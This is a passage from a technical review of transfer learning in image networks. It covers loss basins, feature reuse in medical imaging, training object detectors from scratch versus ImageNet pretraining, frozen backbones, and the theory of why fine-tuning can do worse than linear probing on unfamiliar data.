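They first compared the networks' mistakes. On clip art, one fine-tuned copy got 1,203 test pictures right that the other got wrong, compared with 1,631 for two networks trained from scratch. But the networks trained from scratch made far more mistakes in total. About 16% of each fine-tuned copy's mistakes were ones the other copy didn't make, compared with about 13% for the networks trained from scratch, so the fine-tuned copies shared a slightly smaller proportion of their mistakes. The X-ray results are better evidence, because there the fine-tuned copies shared a larger proportion of their mistakes for all five conditions.

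The researchers also measured the distance between the two sets of weights, as the square root of the sum of squared differences.

| Task | Two fine-tuned copies | Two trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 193 | 815 |
| Clip art | 178 | 822 |
| Line drawings | 219 | 777 |
| Chest X-rays | 200 | 255 |

On the three DomainNet tasks, the fine-tuned copies were about four times closer together than the copies trained from random weights. On X-rays the difference was small. For the reason given earlier, it is more useful to compare how far each network moved from its own starting weights, which Neyshabur and colleagues report on a different scale. On clip art, the pretrained network moved a distance of 5,668 and the randomly initialized one moved 23,249. On X-rays, the pretrained network moved further than the randomly initialized one (4,984 against 4,174), so this test gives weak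 support for reuse on that task.

The CKA scores for X-rays suggest the same. Neyshabur and colleagues describe two fine-tuned copies as highly similar across layers, but their table supports this less well than their description implies.

| Networks compared | First layer | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 (top) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two fine-tuned copies | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
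| Fine-tuned and pretrained | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Two trained from scratch | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

The description holds only for the lower layers, and only in comparison with the bottom row. In the top stage, the two copies score 0.16 against each other, and a fine-tuned network scores 0.05 against the pretrained network it came from. Taken at face value, these scores mean that fine-tuning on X-rays replaced the top-stage features almost completely, and that each run replaced them differently. On clip art, a fine-tuned network scored 0.50 against the pretrained one in the top stage, which fits with clip art being more similar to ImageNet photographs than X-rays are.

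The scores of 0.00 between two working networks in the bottom row are a reason to doubt the absolute values. They are hard to reconcile with the work of Kornblith and colleagues, who argue that a similarity measure should rate networks trained from different random starts as similar. In their tests, CKA matched the corresponding layers of such networks almost every time. The ranking of the rows is more believable than the numbers.

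### Loss basins

The best-known result of the paper concerns the loss between two solutions. Let Θ and Θ′ be all the weights of two trained networks. For any λ between 0 and 1, one can build a network with weights

Θ_λ = (1 − λ)Θ + λΘ′

so that λ = 0.5 gives the plain average. Averaging two good networks usually produces a bad one, and the loss rises along the way to form a barrier. Neyshabur and colleagues found such barriers between networks trained from scratch, even when both had started from the same random weights. Between two fine-tuned copies they found none, and some networks along the line did slightly better than either end.

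They conclude that the copies lie in the same loss basin, a region of weight settings within which one can move in a straight line between good solutions without the loss rising. Their formal definition requires the loss inside the region to stay close to its average, with a mean deviation of at most ε. It also requires the loss just outside the region to exceed that average by at least 2ε, both after a random step of typical size δ from the edge and after a similar step that continues the line through two points inside. For photographs, the two copies lay in a region with an average test error of 21.1% and ε of 0.38 points. They found no reasonable value of ε for pairs trained from scratch. However, they searched only along the line through the two solutions, which is one direction among more than 20 million.

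Two fine-tuned copies probably share a basin because they start from the same pretrained weights, whose features already work. Each run then needs only modest changes, so differences in the order of the training images do not send the runs far apart. Early in training from scratch, small differences can lead to quite different arrangements of the same abilities. For example, the first unit of a layer might detect fur and the second grass in one network, while the roles are reversed in another. Both networks work, but averaging their weights makes each unit respond equally to fur and grass, so the layers above can no longer tell them apart.

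Two networks with a barrier between them may still have learned much the same features. *Transferring Learning Trajectories of Neural Networks* (Chijiwa, 2023) reports that Entezari and colleagues could connect networks from different random starts in a straight line once they had reordered the units of one to match the other. If there is no barrier, fine-tuning has not scrambled the order of the units. Reuse in the strict sense requires this, but an unscrambled order does not establish how much the new task relies on the old features. The X-ray copies had no barrier between them, yet their top stages scored only 0.16.

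DomainNet uses the same 345 classes for every style of picture, so Neyshabur and colleagues could average the weights of two copies of a pretrained network, one fine-tuned on photographs and the other on clip art. Weighted averages of the two did better than either network alone, and the researchers concluded that all the fine-tuned networks lay in the same basin of the loss landscape.

Engineers now rely on this finding when they merge language models by averaging their weights. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls a shared pretrained start the single most important factor in making such averages work. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) presents the finding as a theorem about any model fine-tuned on any task and attributes it to Neyshabur and colleagues. But they reported experiments with one architecture on four image datasets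 and did not prove a theorem. The proof built on it also assumes that the basin is roughly convex, which amounts to assuming that the loss stays low along the straight line between the two models.

Copies of one pretrained network commonly share a basin after ordinary fine-tuning, but researchers found exceptions early. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) examines language networks fine-tuned on tasks such as recognising paraphrases, and finds that copies of one pretrained network can settle in a small set of basins. Networks in the same basin tended to handle unfamiliar data in the same way. For large language models, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, report that when they disturb the weights at random, the region of stable performance grows with the size of the model. In the worst directions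 the loss rises sharply, and they find that fine-tuning meant to do harm moves in nearly those directions, so a fine-tuning run is not guaranteed to stay inside the basin.

### Transferring weights or only their statistics

Matsoukas and colleagues pointed out that both earlier groups had drawn their medical evidence from very large datasets and convolutional networks. They compared three initializations across five medical datasets and four architectures, running each combination five times. The first initialization copied the pretrained weights (WT). The second copied only their statistics (ST), drawing each layer's weights from a normal distribution with the pretrained mean and variance, as Raghu and colleagues had done. The third was an ordinary random initialization (RI).

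The share of the gain that needs the actual weights is then

(WT − ST) / (WT − RI)

Matsoukas and colleagues divided by WT instead, so their ratio measures the size of the effect rather than its share of the gain. The table applies the formula above to their scores for ResNet-50 and for DeiT-S, a vision transformer of similar size. "All" means the statistics alone did no better than a random start.

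| Collection | Images | Distance from ImageNet | ResNet-50 gain | Share from weights | DeiT-S gain | Share from weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions (ISIC 2019) | 25,331 | 141 | 0.131 | All | 0.248 | 88% |
| Mammograms (CBIS-DDSM) | 10,239 | 155 | 0.038 | 63% | 0.042 | All |
| Retinas (APTOS 2019) | 3,662 | 160 | 0.043 | 93% | 0.210 | 82% |
| Chest X-rays (CheXpert) | 224,316 | 181 | 0.004 | All | 0.052 | All |
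| Lymph node tissue (PatchCamelyon) | 327,680 | 202 | 0.012 | 8% | 0.041 | All |

The distance is a standard measure that compares an image network's activations on two datasets. Gains can be compared across a row but not down a column, because the researchers used AUC for some datasets and recall or agreement with doctors' grades for others.

Matsoukas and colleagues conclude that pretraining helps more when the new dataset is small, when it resembles ImageNet, and when the architecture has fewer built-in assumptions about images. Their data can't fully separate the effects of size and similarity, because the two largest datasets are also the two least like ImageNet. But similarity may matter independently of size, since pretraining helped ResNet-50 most on the skin lesion dataset, even though two of the others are smaller.

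Architecture had a clear effect on how much the reused features mattered. A convolutional network processes small neighbourhoods by design, whereas a vision transformer has to learn to do so. DeiT-S learned this from ImageNet, and its lower layers kept a mixture of local and wide-ranging attention after fine-tuning. When it started with only the statistics of the pretrained weights, it attended widely in every layer and never learned the local pattern, even from the largest medical datasets. This explains why it depended on the pretrained weights on every dataset. A version with only the first five of its twelve blocks did about as well as the full model.

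They also reset one layer at a time to its starting value after fine-tuning. Networks that had started from copied weights usually lost little performance, which means that fine-tuning had made few essential changes. ResNet-50 was sensitive to this in its final layers, where the features had to adapt to the new task. CKA gave similar results, and with more training data, features began to change at lower layers. *Benchmarking transferability of SSL pretraining to same and different modality segmentation tasks* (2026) reports the same pattern for networks that outline tumours and organs in CT scans, with high similarity in the low and middle layers and large changes near the top. Its results for MRI scans were less regular.

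CKA supports these conclusions only when it compares a network with its own earlier state. *Learning Features, Not Layouts* (2026) instead compares pretrained medical networks with networks trained from scratch. It treats a high CKA score as a sign of reuse, though it describes the score as a correlate and not direct proof. Even calling it a correlate may claim too much, because if a network trained from scratch arrives at the same features, pretraining was not needed to obtain them.

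### The share due to reuse

Copying the weights accounted for at least 60% of the gain in 19 of the 20 combinations of architecture and collection, all except ResNet-50 on lymph node tissue. In nine of the 20, the statistics-only start did worse than an ordinary random start. Matsoukas and colleagues agree with the earlier studies that, for convolutional networks on large and distant collections, most of the small remaining benefit comes from weight statistics. Their X-ray scores do not support this, because ResNet-50 scored 0.794 with statistics alone and 0.796 with a random start. The gain from copying the weights was 0.004, which is too small to divide meaningfully between weight statistics and reused features.

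These shares are upper limits on reuse. Copying the weights also transfers the correlations among them, which can help training even if they aren't features, and the statistics-only start removes both, so it can't separate their effects. The two studies that used this start also disagree about small collections of retina photographs. Matsoukas and colleagues attribute 93% of ResNet-50's gain to the actual weights with 3,662 images, while the scores of Raghu and colleagues imply only 27% with 10,000. The studies used different scores, image sizes and training settings, and one predicted five grades of disease while the other predicted whether a patient needed a specialist. Neither group tested which of these differences matters.

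Feature reuse plausibly explains most of the accuracy that vision transformers gain from pretraining, at every dataset size tested. The results on skin lesions and shuffled photographs indicate that the same is true of convolutional networks when the new images resemble ImageNet. For convolutional networks on small datasets unlike ImageNet, estimates of the share explained by reuse range from about a quarter to nearly all. With hundreds of thousands of such images, pretraining adds at most about a point of accuracy.

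Less of the gain in training speed depends on feature reuse. Pretraining still sped up training when Raghu and colleagues destroyed the pretrained features and when Neyshabur and colleagues destroyed the shapes in the images. But Matsoukas and colleagues found that convolutional networks trained steadily faster with each additional layer of copied pretrained weights, so the scale of the weights cannot explain the whole gain.

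## Can training from scratch match ImageNet pretraining?

In *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training* (2018), He, Girshick and Dollár found that pretraining did not improve the final result on ordinary photographs once the new dataset was large enough. Pretraining also added little on large collections of medical images, where one would expect it to help less.

The experiments used COCO, a dataset with about 118,000 training photographs in which people have marked objects of 80 kinds with boxes, about seven per picture. An object detection network has to draw these boxes and name the object in each. Its score, average precision (AP), runs from 0 to 100 and falls when the network misses objects or reports ones that are not there. A box counts as correct only if it overlaps the true box closely enough, and the usual COCO score averages AP over ten overlap thresholds.

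Most detectors have a large network, called the backbone, that computes features from the image, and smaller parts that propose boxes and label them. Engineers usually initialized the backbone with weights pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned the whole detector.

### Longer training and a different normalization

He and colleagues took a standard detector, Mask R-CNN, and changed only two things so that it could learn from random weights.

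Most image networks of the time used batch normalization, which rescales activations by their average and spread over the pictures in the current training batch. Detectors need large pictures, so only a few fit in memory (two per GPU in these experiments), and an average over two pictures is unreliable. Fine-tuning can avoid this problem by keeping the averages from pretraining fixed, but a randomly initialized network has none to keep. The researchers therefore used either group normalization, which does not depend on the batch, or a version of batch normalization that computes its averages over the pictures on all the GPUs. Some of the apparent need for pretraining had been an optimization problem that had little to do with features. VGG-16, an older backbone that needed no normalization layers, reached an AP of 35.2 from suitably scaled random weights, compared with 35.6 from ImageNet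 weights.

They also trained for longer. Fine-tuning usually took 90,000 or 180,000 steps, and they went up to 540,000.

| Backbone and start | 180,000 steps | 270,000 | 360,000 | 450,000 | 540,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, random | 36.8 | 39.5 | 40.6 | 40.7 | 41.3 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 40.3 | 40.8 | 40.9 | 40.9 | 41.1 |
| ResNet-101, random | 38.2 | 41.0 | 41.8 | 42.2 | 42.7 |
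| ResNet-101, ImageNet | 41.8 | 42.3 | 42.3 | 41.9 | 42.2 |

At 180,000 steps, the pretrained detectors led by more than three points. That gap overstated the benefit of pretraining, because the pretrained detectors had nearly finished learning by then and those trained from scratch had not.

Tripling the number of steps when training from scratch is roughly fair once pretraining is counted. Pretraining typically takes 100 passes through 1.28 million ImageNet pictures. COCO pictures have about 21 times as many pixels, so it makes sense to compare the totals in pixels. Pretraining plus 180,000 steps of fine-tuning processes about 9.4 trillion pixels, and training from scratch for 540,000 steps processes about 9.1 trillion.

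A much larger detector, with a backbone called ResNeXt-152, reached 50.9 from scratch and 50.3 from ImageNet weights. The winners of the 2017 COCO competition, who used pretraining, scored 50.5. Of the 50.9 points, 4.5 came from two standard refinements: extra stages that correct the boxes, and averaging over several image sizes. These gaps of a few tenths are too small to show that training from scratch is better, and He and colleagues claim only that it is no worse.

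The gap was larger when scoring required precise boxes. At a strict overlap threshold, the scratch-trained detectors led by 1.0 point with ResNet-50 and 0.8 with ResNet-101. In locating human joints, scratch training caught up without any extra training steps. ImageNet labels identify what is in a picture but not where it is, which probably explains why pretraining on them helps less with tasks that depend on position.

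### How little data is too little

The researchers then shrank the training set. At each size, they tuned the settings for the pretrained detector and reused them for the detector that started from random weights, which biases the comparison towards pretraining.

| COCO training pictures | From ImageNet weights | From scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 118,000 | 41.1 | 41.3 |
| 35,000 | 36.3 | 36.3 |
| 10,000 | 26.0 | 25.9 |
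| 3,500 | 16.0 | 9.3 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.5 |

Training from scratch starts to fall behind ImageNet pretraining when the training set shrinks to somewhere between 3,500 and 10,000 images. With 1,000 images, the randomly initialized detector reached the same training loss as the pretrained one, but more slowly, so it had overfitted rather than failed to learn. A separate search for hyperparameters that suited it raised its score only to 5.4.

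Pretraining also scored higher than training from scratch on Pascal VOC, 82.7 to 77.6, even though VOC has 15,000 training pictures. VOC pictures have only 2.3 marked objects on average, and He and colleagues suspect that this has the same effect as having fewer pictures. The object counts are consistent with that, since VOC has about 35,000 objects, closer to the roughly 25,000 in 3,500 COCO pictures than to the 70,000 in 10,000. VOC also has only 20 categories, which may be part of the explanation.

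Even on COCO, the amount of data at which training from scratch matches pretraining can vary. *Rethinking Pre-training and Self-training* (Zoph, Ghiasi and colleagues, 2020) trained detectors on 20% of COCO, about 24,000 images, and starting from ImageNet weights raised the score from 30.7 to 33.3. Based on the earlier results, pretraining should have made no difference at that size. The paper used a different detector with a larger and more accurate backbone, EfficientNet-B7, and heavier image augmentation, either of which could have moved the threshold.

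On the full collection, their results were even less favorable to pretraining. They trained each detector until more steps stopped helping, and varied data augmentation, the random alteration of training pictures. With simple flips and crops, ImageNet weights raised the score by 0.3 points. With the strongest augmentation, they lowered it by a full point, from 44.3 to 43.3. With a ResNet-50 backbone, ImageNet's supervised weights and weights from SimCLR, a method that learns from unlabelled pictures, both lowered the score by 0.7 points.

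The ImageNet pictures themselves were still useful. In self-training, Zoph and colleagues trained a detector on COCO, used it to draw boxes on ImageNet pictures, and trained a new detector on both sets. This added 1.3 points on the full COCO collection and 3.4 on the 20% sample. On the 20% sample, they also trained a randomly initialized network on ImageNet classification and COCO detection at the same time, which added 2.9 points, slightly more than pretraining did. They suspect that features learned for ImageNet alone may discard information about position, which a detector needs. The scores fit that explanation but cannot confirm it. Fine-tuning a pretrained network was still between 1.3 and 8 times faster than training from scratch or self-training.

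### Supervised and masked pretraining

Li, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking Detection Transfer Learning with Vision Transformers*, repeated the comparison with vision transformers as backbones. They put ViT-B and the larger ViT-L into an updated Mask R-CNN and tuned the main training settings with the same procedure for every initialization. They trained detectors with pretrained backbones for up to 100 epochs on COCO and those with randomly initialized backbones for up to 400.

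| Start of the backbone | ViT-B | ViT-L |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 48.9 | 50.7 |
| ImageNet with labels | 47.9 | 49.3 |
| MoCo v3 (unlabelled pictures) | 47.9 | 49.3 |
| BEiT (masked pictures) | 49.8 | 53.3 |
| MAE (masked pictures) | 50.3 | 53.3 |

Scratch training again beat supervised ImageNet pretraining, by 1.0 points with ViT-B and 1.4 with ViT-L, but it did worse than masked pretraining, which resembles BERT's. In masked pretraining, many patches of an image are hidden and the network learns to predict their contents, either as pixels (MAE) or as codes from a separate network (BEiT). It beat scratch training by 2.6 points with ViT-L, nearly twice its gain with ViT-B. All the pretrained detectors reached their best scores about four times faster than those trained from scratch.

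MAE was pretrained for 1,600 passes through ImageNet, and the supervised ViT-L for 200. Shorter pretraining lowered MAE's score considerably, although 800 passes gave most of the benefit. Unlike MAE, BEiT did not rely on ImageNet alone, because its codes came from a network trained on about 250 million other images.

Kaiming He and colleagues called ImageNet pretraining a historical workaround for a lack of data and computing power. Later results support this view for supervised pretraining when the target task is COCO. But masked pretraining on the same ImageNet photographs, without the labels, gave better results than training from scratch on COCO's 118,000 images.

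### Fine-grained classification

In classification, networks usually keep some advantage from ImageNet weights. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Kornblith, Shlens and Le, 2018) compared linear probing, fine-tuning and training from scratch for 16 convolutional networks on 12 datasets, which had between 2,040 and 75,750 training images each. The paper measures accuracy p as the log odds log(p/(1 − p)), so a rise from 98% to 99% counts for more than a rise from 50% to 51%.

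Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to do better on the new datasets. The correlation was 0.99 for linear probing, 0.96 for fine-tuning and 0.55 for training from scratch. Training from scratch tests whether better architectures help without pretrained weights. With this method, the correlation was 0.86 on the larger datasets, but weak and not statistically significant on the seven with fewer than 10,000 images.

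The correlation of 0.99 holds only for networks pretrained in the same way. Among publicly available networks, the correlation for linear probing was low because some were trained with settings, such as label smoothing, that barely changed ImageNet accuracy but made the frozen features much worse for other tasks. These settings mattered far less after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning presumably changed the features enough to undo most of the damage, so good results after fine-tuning do not require good frozen features.

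Fine-tuning beat linear probing in 179 of 192 combinations of network and dataset, and beat training from scratch in 189. Its advantage over training from scratch was very small on two fine-grained datasets. The best network scored 93.3% with pretraining and 92.7% without it on 196 car models, and 89.0% with pretraining and 88.8% without it on 100 kinds of aircraft. ImageNet has more car pictures than the car dataset (12,455 against 8,144), but only ten broad car classes, such as sports car, so features learned from it may not separate two model years of the same car.

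The best method also depended on the number of examples per class. Kornblith, Shlens and Le trained Inception v4 on subsets of increasing size. With between 47 and 800 images in total, too few to improve the pretrained features safely, linear probing did as well as fine-tuning or better. With more images, fine-tuning did better, and on the fine-grained datasets training from scratch started to catch up. On aircraft, it matched fine-tuning at 16 images per class, or 1,600 in total. Pretraining still saved time where it hardly changed the final accuracy. Averaged over the datasets, fine-tuning needed 26 passes through the data to come close to its best accuracy, and training from scratch needed 444.

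### What equal accuracy leaves open

When a randomly initialized network matches a pretrained one, the match shows that the task did not require pretraining, but not that the pretrained network discarded its features during fine-tuning. It may have kept its edge and texture detectors while the other network learned its own. He and colleagues say training from scratch is slower because the network has to learn low-level features that pretraining would have supplied. They also mention that engineers commonly freeze the filters of the first few layers during fine-tuning. A detector trained this way necessarily reuses those features, however well one trained from scratch performs. Networks with similar accuracy can also differ internally, as the scratch-trained networks of Neyshabur and colleagues did when they reached different loss basins.

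Cases where the final scores differ are better evidence of what survives fine-tuning. If long fine-tuning erased the effect of the starting weights, every start would end at about the same score. But Zoph and colleagues found that ImageNet weights left a detector a point worse off even after it had stopped improving, and Li and colleagues found that two starts for the same ViT-L ended four points apart. Some effect of pretraining persisted, whether it helped or harmed the detector. The cause may not have been features, since Raghu and colleagues showed that the scale of the weights can also affect training. But the error analysis by Li and colleagues suggests that it was. All their detectors were about equally good at naming objects they had located correctly, but those with masked pretraining missed fewer objects and placed their boxes better.

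Freezing the backbone tests more directly whether pretrained features are good enough for a new task. In *Proper Reuse of Image Classification Features Improves Object Detection*, Vasconcelos, Birodkar and Dumoulin (2022) froze ImageNet backbones and trained only the rest of the detector. This consistently improved many different detectors compared with fine-tuning the backbone, provided that the remaining parts had enough capacity and a suitable structure. The ImageNet features were therefore already good enough for detection without fine-tuning.

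### Detectors with frozen backbones

Larger backbones have strengthened the case for freezing. *Could Giant Pretrained Image Models Extract Universal Representations?* (2022) describes a frozen backbone with 3 billion weights that reached 60.0 on COCO. In *DINOv3* (2025), Siméoni, Vo and colleagues at Meta trained a vision transformer with about 7 billion weights on unlabeled images, then froze it and trained a detector on top.

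| System | Backbone | Weights trained for detection | COCO | COCO, several picture sizes | COCO-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 with Co-DETR | Fine-tuned | 300 million | 65.4 | 65.9 | 63.7 |
| PEspatial with DETA | Fine-tuned | 2 billion | 65.3 | 66.0 | 64.0 |
| DINOv3 with Plain-DETR | Frozen | 100 million | 65.6 | 66.1 | 66.4 |

On COCO, the frozen system and the fine-tuned systems score nearly the same. The detector's 100 million trained weights outnumber those in a whole ViT-B, so it had plenty of room to compute new features from the frozen ones. It also trained on Objects365, a larger detection dataset, before COCO. Siméoni and colleagues needed 927 million trained weights on the same backbone to match the best fine-tuned system's score of 63.0 at labelling every pixel of an image.

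Fine-tuning can still add accuracy. *VL-DINO* (2026) reports COCO scores of 51.5 and 53.1 for two sizes of a pretrained detector when only the classification layers were trained, and 55.9 and 57.5 when all the weights were trained. The 4.4-point gain at both sizes may not come from better backbone features, because training only the classification layers also froze the parts that place the boxes.

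Testing a network with its backbone frozen can also understate how much its pretraining helps after fine-tuning. *Rethinking Transfer Learning for Industrial Inspection* (2026) compares two versions of a small convolutional network, one pretrained on ImageNet labels and one trained to imitate DINOv3. On outlining individual objects in the RarePlanes dataset, the ImageNet version was better with the backbone frozen, but the DINOv3 version scored higher after full fine-tuning, 84.5 to 82.9.

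Meta's frozen detector had its clearest lead on COCO-O, which has the same categories as COCO but images from six other kinds of source. It scored 66.4 there, 2.4 points above the best fine-tuned detector in the comparison. The systems also differ in size and pretraining data, so these results don't show how much of that lead came from freezing the backbone.

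## Why can fine-tuning do worse than a linear probe on unfamiliar data?

Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of a pretrained network and trained only a linear probe on another, which isolated the effect of freezing better than the detector comparisons did. On average, fine-tuning was more accurate on familiar data (85.1% to 82.9%) but much less accurate on unfamiliar data (59.3% to 66.2%). They proved for a much simpler network that this weakness comes from feature distortion.

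### A network with two linear layers

The proof concerns a network without any nonlinear functions:

f(x) = vᵀBx

The input x is a list of d numbers, B is a table of weights that turns them into k features, and v is the task head. The correct answers come from a function of the same form, y = v⋆ᵀB⋆x, so the same ideal features B⋆ work for both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Pretraining has produced features B₀ within a distance ε of the ideal ones. Rotations of the features don't count towards this distance, because the task head can undo them.

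The fine-tuning data are a table X with one input per row and a list Y of correct answers. These inputs do not cover the whole input space. Kumar and colleagues suggest picturing 10,000 input dimensions, 100 features, and training inputs that span about 5,000 directions. The loss is the squared error ‖XBᵀv − Y‖², and its gradient for B is

2v(XBᵀv − Y)ᵀX

If a direction u is at right angles to every training input, then Xu = 0 and the gradient multiplied by u is also zero. Gradient descent therefore never changes Bu, the features that the network computes for u. It does change the features for directions that occur in the training inputs. The task head applies the same weights v to both, but training adjusts v to suit only the features that changed.

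The task head v and the features B also cannot change independently. When fine-tuning takes very small steps, vvᵀ − BBᵀ stays constant, so if v must change a lot, B must change too.

### A worked example with one training point

Suppose the true function is x₁ + x₂ and pretraining has produced exactly the right feature, B = (1, 1). The only training point is (1, 0), with label 1, so the direction (0, 1) never appears in training.

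Linear probing keeps B fixed and needs v·1 = 1, so v = 1. The network then computes x₁ + x₂, which is correct everywhere.

Fine-tuning starts from v = 0 and changes v and B = (b₁, b₂) together. The second weight b₂ stays at 1, because the training point has a zero in that position. The other two weights change at the rates

dv/dt = 2(1 − vb₁)b₁ and db₁/dt = 2(1 − vb₁)v

Multiplying the first equation by v and the second by b₁ gives the same right-hand side, so v² and b₁² grow by equal amounts. The difference v² − b₁² therefore stays at its starting value, 0² − 1² = −1. Training stops when the network fits its one point, which happens when vb₁ = 1. Substituting b₁ = 1/v into v² − b₁² = −1 gives v⁴ + v² − 1 = 0, so v² = 0.618, v = 0.786 and b₁ = 1.272.

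The fine-tuned network outputs 0.786 × 1.272 ≈ 1 on the training point, which is correct. On the unseen point (0, 1) it outputs 0.786 × 1 = 0.786, but the correct output is 1. Fine-tuning made the feature more sensitive to x₁ and shrank the task head to compensate. The feature's weight on x₂ never changed, so the smaller task head makes the output for x₂ too low.

Stopping earlier does not help, because no stage of training gives the correct output on both points. To be correct on (0, 1), the task head would need v = 1, but b₁ would then be √2 and the network would output 1.41 on its training point.

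The size of the error depends on where the task head starts.

| Starting v | Final v | Final b₁ | Answer on (0, 1), correct value 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.786 | 1.272 | 0.786 |
| 0.5 | 0.832 | 1.201 | 0.832 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.817 | 0.550 | 1.817 |

If the head starts at v = 1, the linear probing solution, there is no training error to correct, so fine-tuning changes neither the head nor the features. This is why LP-FT trains the task head before fine-tuning the whole model.

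The scale of the features matters too. With B = (3, 3), the task head needs to reach only 1/3, so the features hardly change, and fine-tuning with the head started at zero gives 0.994 on the unseen point. Kumar and colleagues fix the scale by giving every row of the pretrained B length 1.

### The lower bound on the error

Their theorem extends the example to any number of features. Write w⋆ = B⋆ᵀv⋆ for the true function as a single list of weights, and L_ood for the average squared error on OOD data. Then at every moment of fine-tuning

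√L_ood ≥ √σ · [ (cos θ / √k) · min(φ, φ²/‖w⋆‖) / (1 + ‖w⋆‖)² − ε ]

The factor σ measures how much the OOD inputs vary in the direction where they vary least. The theorem requires σ to be above zero, so the OOD data must vary in directions where the training data do not.

φ is the initial error of the task head, from φ² = |(v₀ᵀv⋆)² − (v⋆ᵀv⋆)²|, where v₀ is its starting value. A random or zero start usually makes φ large.

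θ is the largest angle between the pretrained features and the set of directions absent from the training data. Its cosine is above zero when every combination of features responds at least partly to some unseen direction. In the example, the feature (1, 1) lies at 45 degrees to the unseen direction (0, 1). A feature of (1, 0) would respond only to the familiar direction, fine-tuning would merely rescale it, and the bound would give no error. Kumar and colleagues show that such exact alignment has probability zero if the training directions are random.

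The error of the pretrained features, ε, has a minus sign in the guarantee. Worse features weaken the guarantee because the pretraining error and the fine-tuning error can cancel. Suppose pretraining had produced B = (1, 1.5). On the unseen point, linear probing would predict 1.5 and fine-tuning would predict 0.786 × 1.5 = 1.18, which is closer to the truth. Kumar and colleagues consider such cancellation very unlikely in general but have not ruled it out.

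The proof follows the example's argument about early stopping. Features for unseen directions do not change, so the network can do well on those directions only if its task head is close to v⋆. To get there from a poor start, the task head has to move a long way, and the features for familiar directions change with it, so the network makes errors on the familiar directions. Whether or not the head gets close to v⋆, the network therefore does badly on some OOD inputs, because the OOD data include both familiar and unseen directions.

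The bound proves that there is an error but gives little information about its size. When the example's feature is rescaled to length 1, the true error is 0.38 on OOD inputs that vary equally in both directions, while the bound guarantees at least 0.24. With k = 100 features, the factor 1/√k alone divides the guarantee by ten. If ε exceeds the first term, the right-hand side is negative and the bound guarantees nothing. The theorem also proves an error in only some unseen directions, though Kumar and colleagues conjecture that fine-tuning errs in all of them.

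As the pretrained features approach the ideal ones, the OOD error of linear probing becomes negligible compared with that of fine-tuning, provided that the training data activate all the features. On familiar data, fine-tuning does better if the pretrained features are slightly wrong, because it can adjust them to fit the training data exactly, while no task head trained on the unadjusted features can achieve an exact fit.

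### Ten tests on real images

Real networks are not linear, and photographs do not divide neatly into seen and unseen directions as the theorem's inputs do, so Kumar and colleagues compared fine-tuning with linear probing on ten OOD test sets. For the ImageNet tests they used a vision transformer from CLIP, a family of networks that OpenAI trained to match pictures with their captions, and for the sketches they used a CLIP ResNet-50. For satellite images they used a ResNet-50 pretrained on unlabelled satellite images, and for the rest a ResNet-50 pretrained on unlabelled ImageNet pictures with MoCo-v2. They chose learning rates by accuracy on held-out familiar data, so the OOD pictures did not influence training.

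| Adapted to | Tested on | Fine-tuning | Linear probing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | STL | 82.4 | 85.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | 92.3 | 82.7 |
| Entity-30 (30 broad categories) | Other subtypes of the same categories | 60.7 | 63.2 |
| Living-17 (17 animal groups) | Other species in the same groups | 77.8 | 82.2 |
| DomainNet sketches | Photographs, paintings, clip art | 55.5 | 79.7 |
| Satellite images, North America | Africa and Europe | 32.0 | 36.6 |
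| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 71.5 | 69.7 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-R (artistic versions) | 52.4 | 70.6 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | 40.5 | 46.4 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-A (photographs that had fooled other networks) | 27.8 | 45.7 |

Linear probing outperformed fine-tuning on eight of the ten datasets. The two exceptions, CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, were designed to match CIFAR-10 and ImageNet as closely as possible, so there was little distribution shift to hurt fine-tuning.

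Linear probing's average lead of 6.9 points comes mostly from three tests, Sketches, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, where it leads by 18 to 24 points. All three of these gaps come from CLIP networks. Linear probing's other five wins are by 2.5 to 6 points, and without the three large gaps its average lead would be about 1.2 points. The ImageNet scores come from single runs, and the fine-tuned satellite score has a margin of error of 3.5 points, almost as large as the amount by which it trails linear probing.

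On familiar data, fine-tuning was more accurate than linear probing on five of the six datasets. The exception was the DomainNet sketches, where fine-tuning scored 84.5% and linear probing 89.4%, although the theory predicts that fine-tuning does better on familiar data. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the training set, about 20,000 pictures, was too small. A small set may not span the familiar inputs, in which case distortion could reduce accuracy on new sketches too. But ordinary overfitting would produce the same result, so DomainNet's gap on unfamiliar data, the largest in the table, is also among the hardest to attribute to distortion.

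### Stopping early and measuring movement

The theorem implies that stopping fine-tuning at the best moment would not fix its poor OOD accuracy. To test this, Kumar and colleagues used accuracy on the OOD data to choose the learning rate and stopping point for fine-tuning, and the one setting for linear probing. Average OOD accuracy rose from 59.3% to 61.3% for fine-tuning and from 66.2% to 67.1% for linear probing, so the gap narrowed only slightly. The order changed on one dataset, the satellite images, where fine-tuning went from 32.0% to 40.2% and overtook linear probing at 37.1%. This brought the number of tests on which fine-tuning did better to three out of ten.

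They also measured how far fine-tuning moved the features of each test picture, using the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between the features before and after. On Living-17 the average distance was 0.0188 for familiar animals and 0.0167 for unfamiliar ones.

The difference is in the direction the theory predicts, and with a margin of error of 0.0001 on each figure, it is unlikely to be due to chance. But it is small. Features of unfamiliar pictures moved 89% as far as those of familiar ones, whereas in the linear network the features of unseen directions do not move at all. Part of the reason may be that a polar bear shares most of its visible properties with the black bears in the training set, so only a small part of its picture is new to the network. The theory requires the network to go wrong only on that part. Still, this difference in average distance cannot show that uneven movement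 caused the 4.4-point loss in accuracy.

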